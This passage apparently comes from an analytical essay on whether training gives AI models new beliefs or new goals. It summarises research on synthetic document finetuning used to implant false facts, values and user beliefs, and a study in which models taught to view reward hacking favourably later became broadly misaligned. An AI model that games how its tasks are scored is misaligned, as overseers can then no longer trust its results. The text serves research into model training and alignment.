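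Designers can also have an agent learn its prior preferences from an expert's behaviour, one of several methods that *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* describes. The counts could then be right or wrong about what the expert is trying to achieve, as long as the agent's own actions don't add to them. So the same arithmetic can produce either a belief about someone's goal or a new goal, depending on where the observations come from.

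### One training method for facts and values

Engineers can use the same method, *synthetic document finetuning*, to change both the facts a language model asserts and the values it expresses. One language model writes many documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assume some claim is true. Engineers then train another model on them.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares 25 models trained this way, each on 10,000 documents about a different fact, with one model trained to accept facts listed in its prompt. The prompt-trained model held to the facts better than an untrained model with the same prompt, but it gave way more easily than the 25 models when someone pushed back over several turns. The paper treats resistance to such pressure as a sign of stronger belief, whereas under the evidence test, resistance to evidence is a sign of a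 goal. These two criteria are consistent only if the person pushing back offers no good evidence.

Implanted beliefs also seem to depend more on repetition than on the quality of the source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that documents work best when they are consistent with each other and clearly reinforce the claim. Their apparent credibility matters less, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakens the belief somewhat. A person weighing testimony would normally care a good deal about who wrote it, so this kind of learning looks closer to the repeated association that Flores excludes.

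Researchers have used similar documents to instil values, according to the survey of earlier work in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses them to train models to behave in particular ways, and *Social Priors* (2026) uses them to change what a model believes about its users.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to change models' attitude to *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by training them on documents that presented it as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking more favourably and were more approving of their own reward-hacking outputs. But when they were later trained on tasks that rewarded such exploits, they still became broadly misaligned, behaving badly in other ways too. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable during the later training itself prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude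 that the documents can steer a model predictably when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they have to override an existing one.

The models' approval could be a new value, or it could be a new belief that people consider reward hacking acceptable. The training method and the approving statements are consistent with either. To test which it is, an experimenter could tell the models that the documents were fabricated. A belief based on the documents should then weaken, but a value that the training merely caused would not have to.
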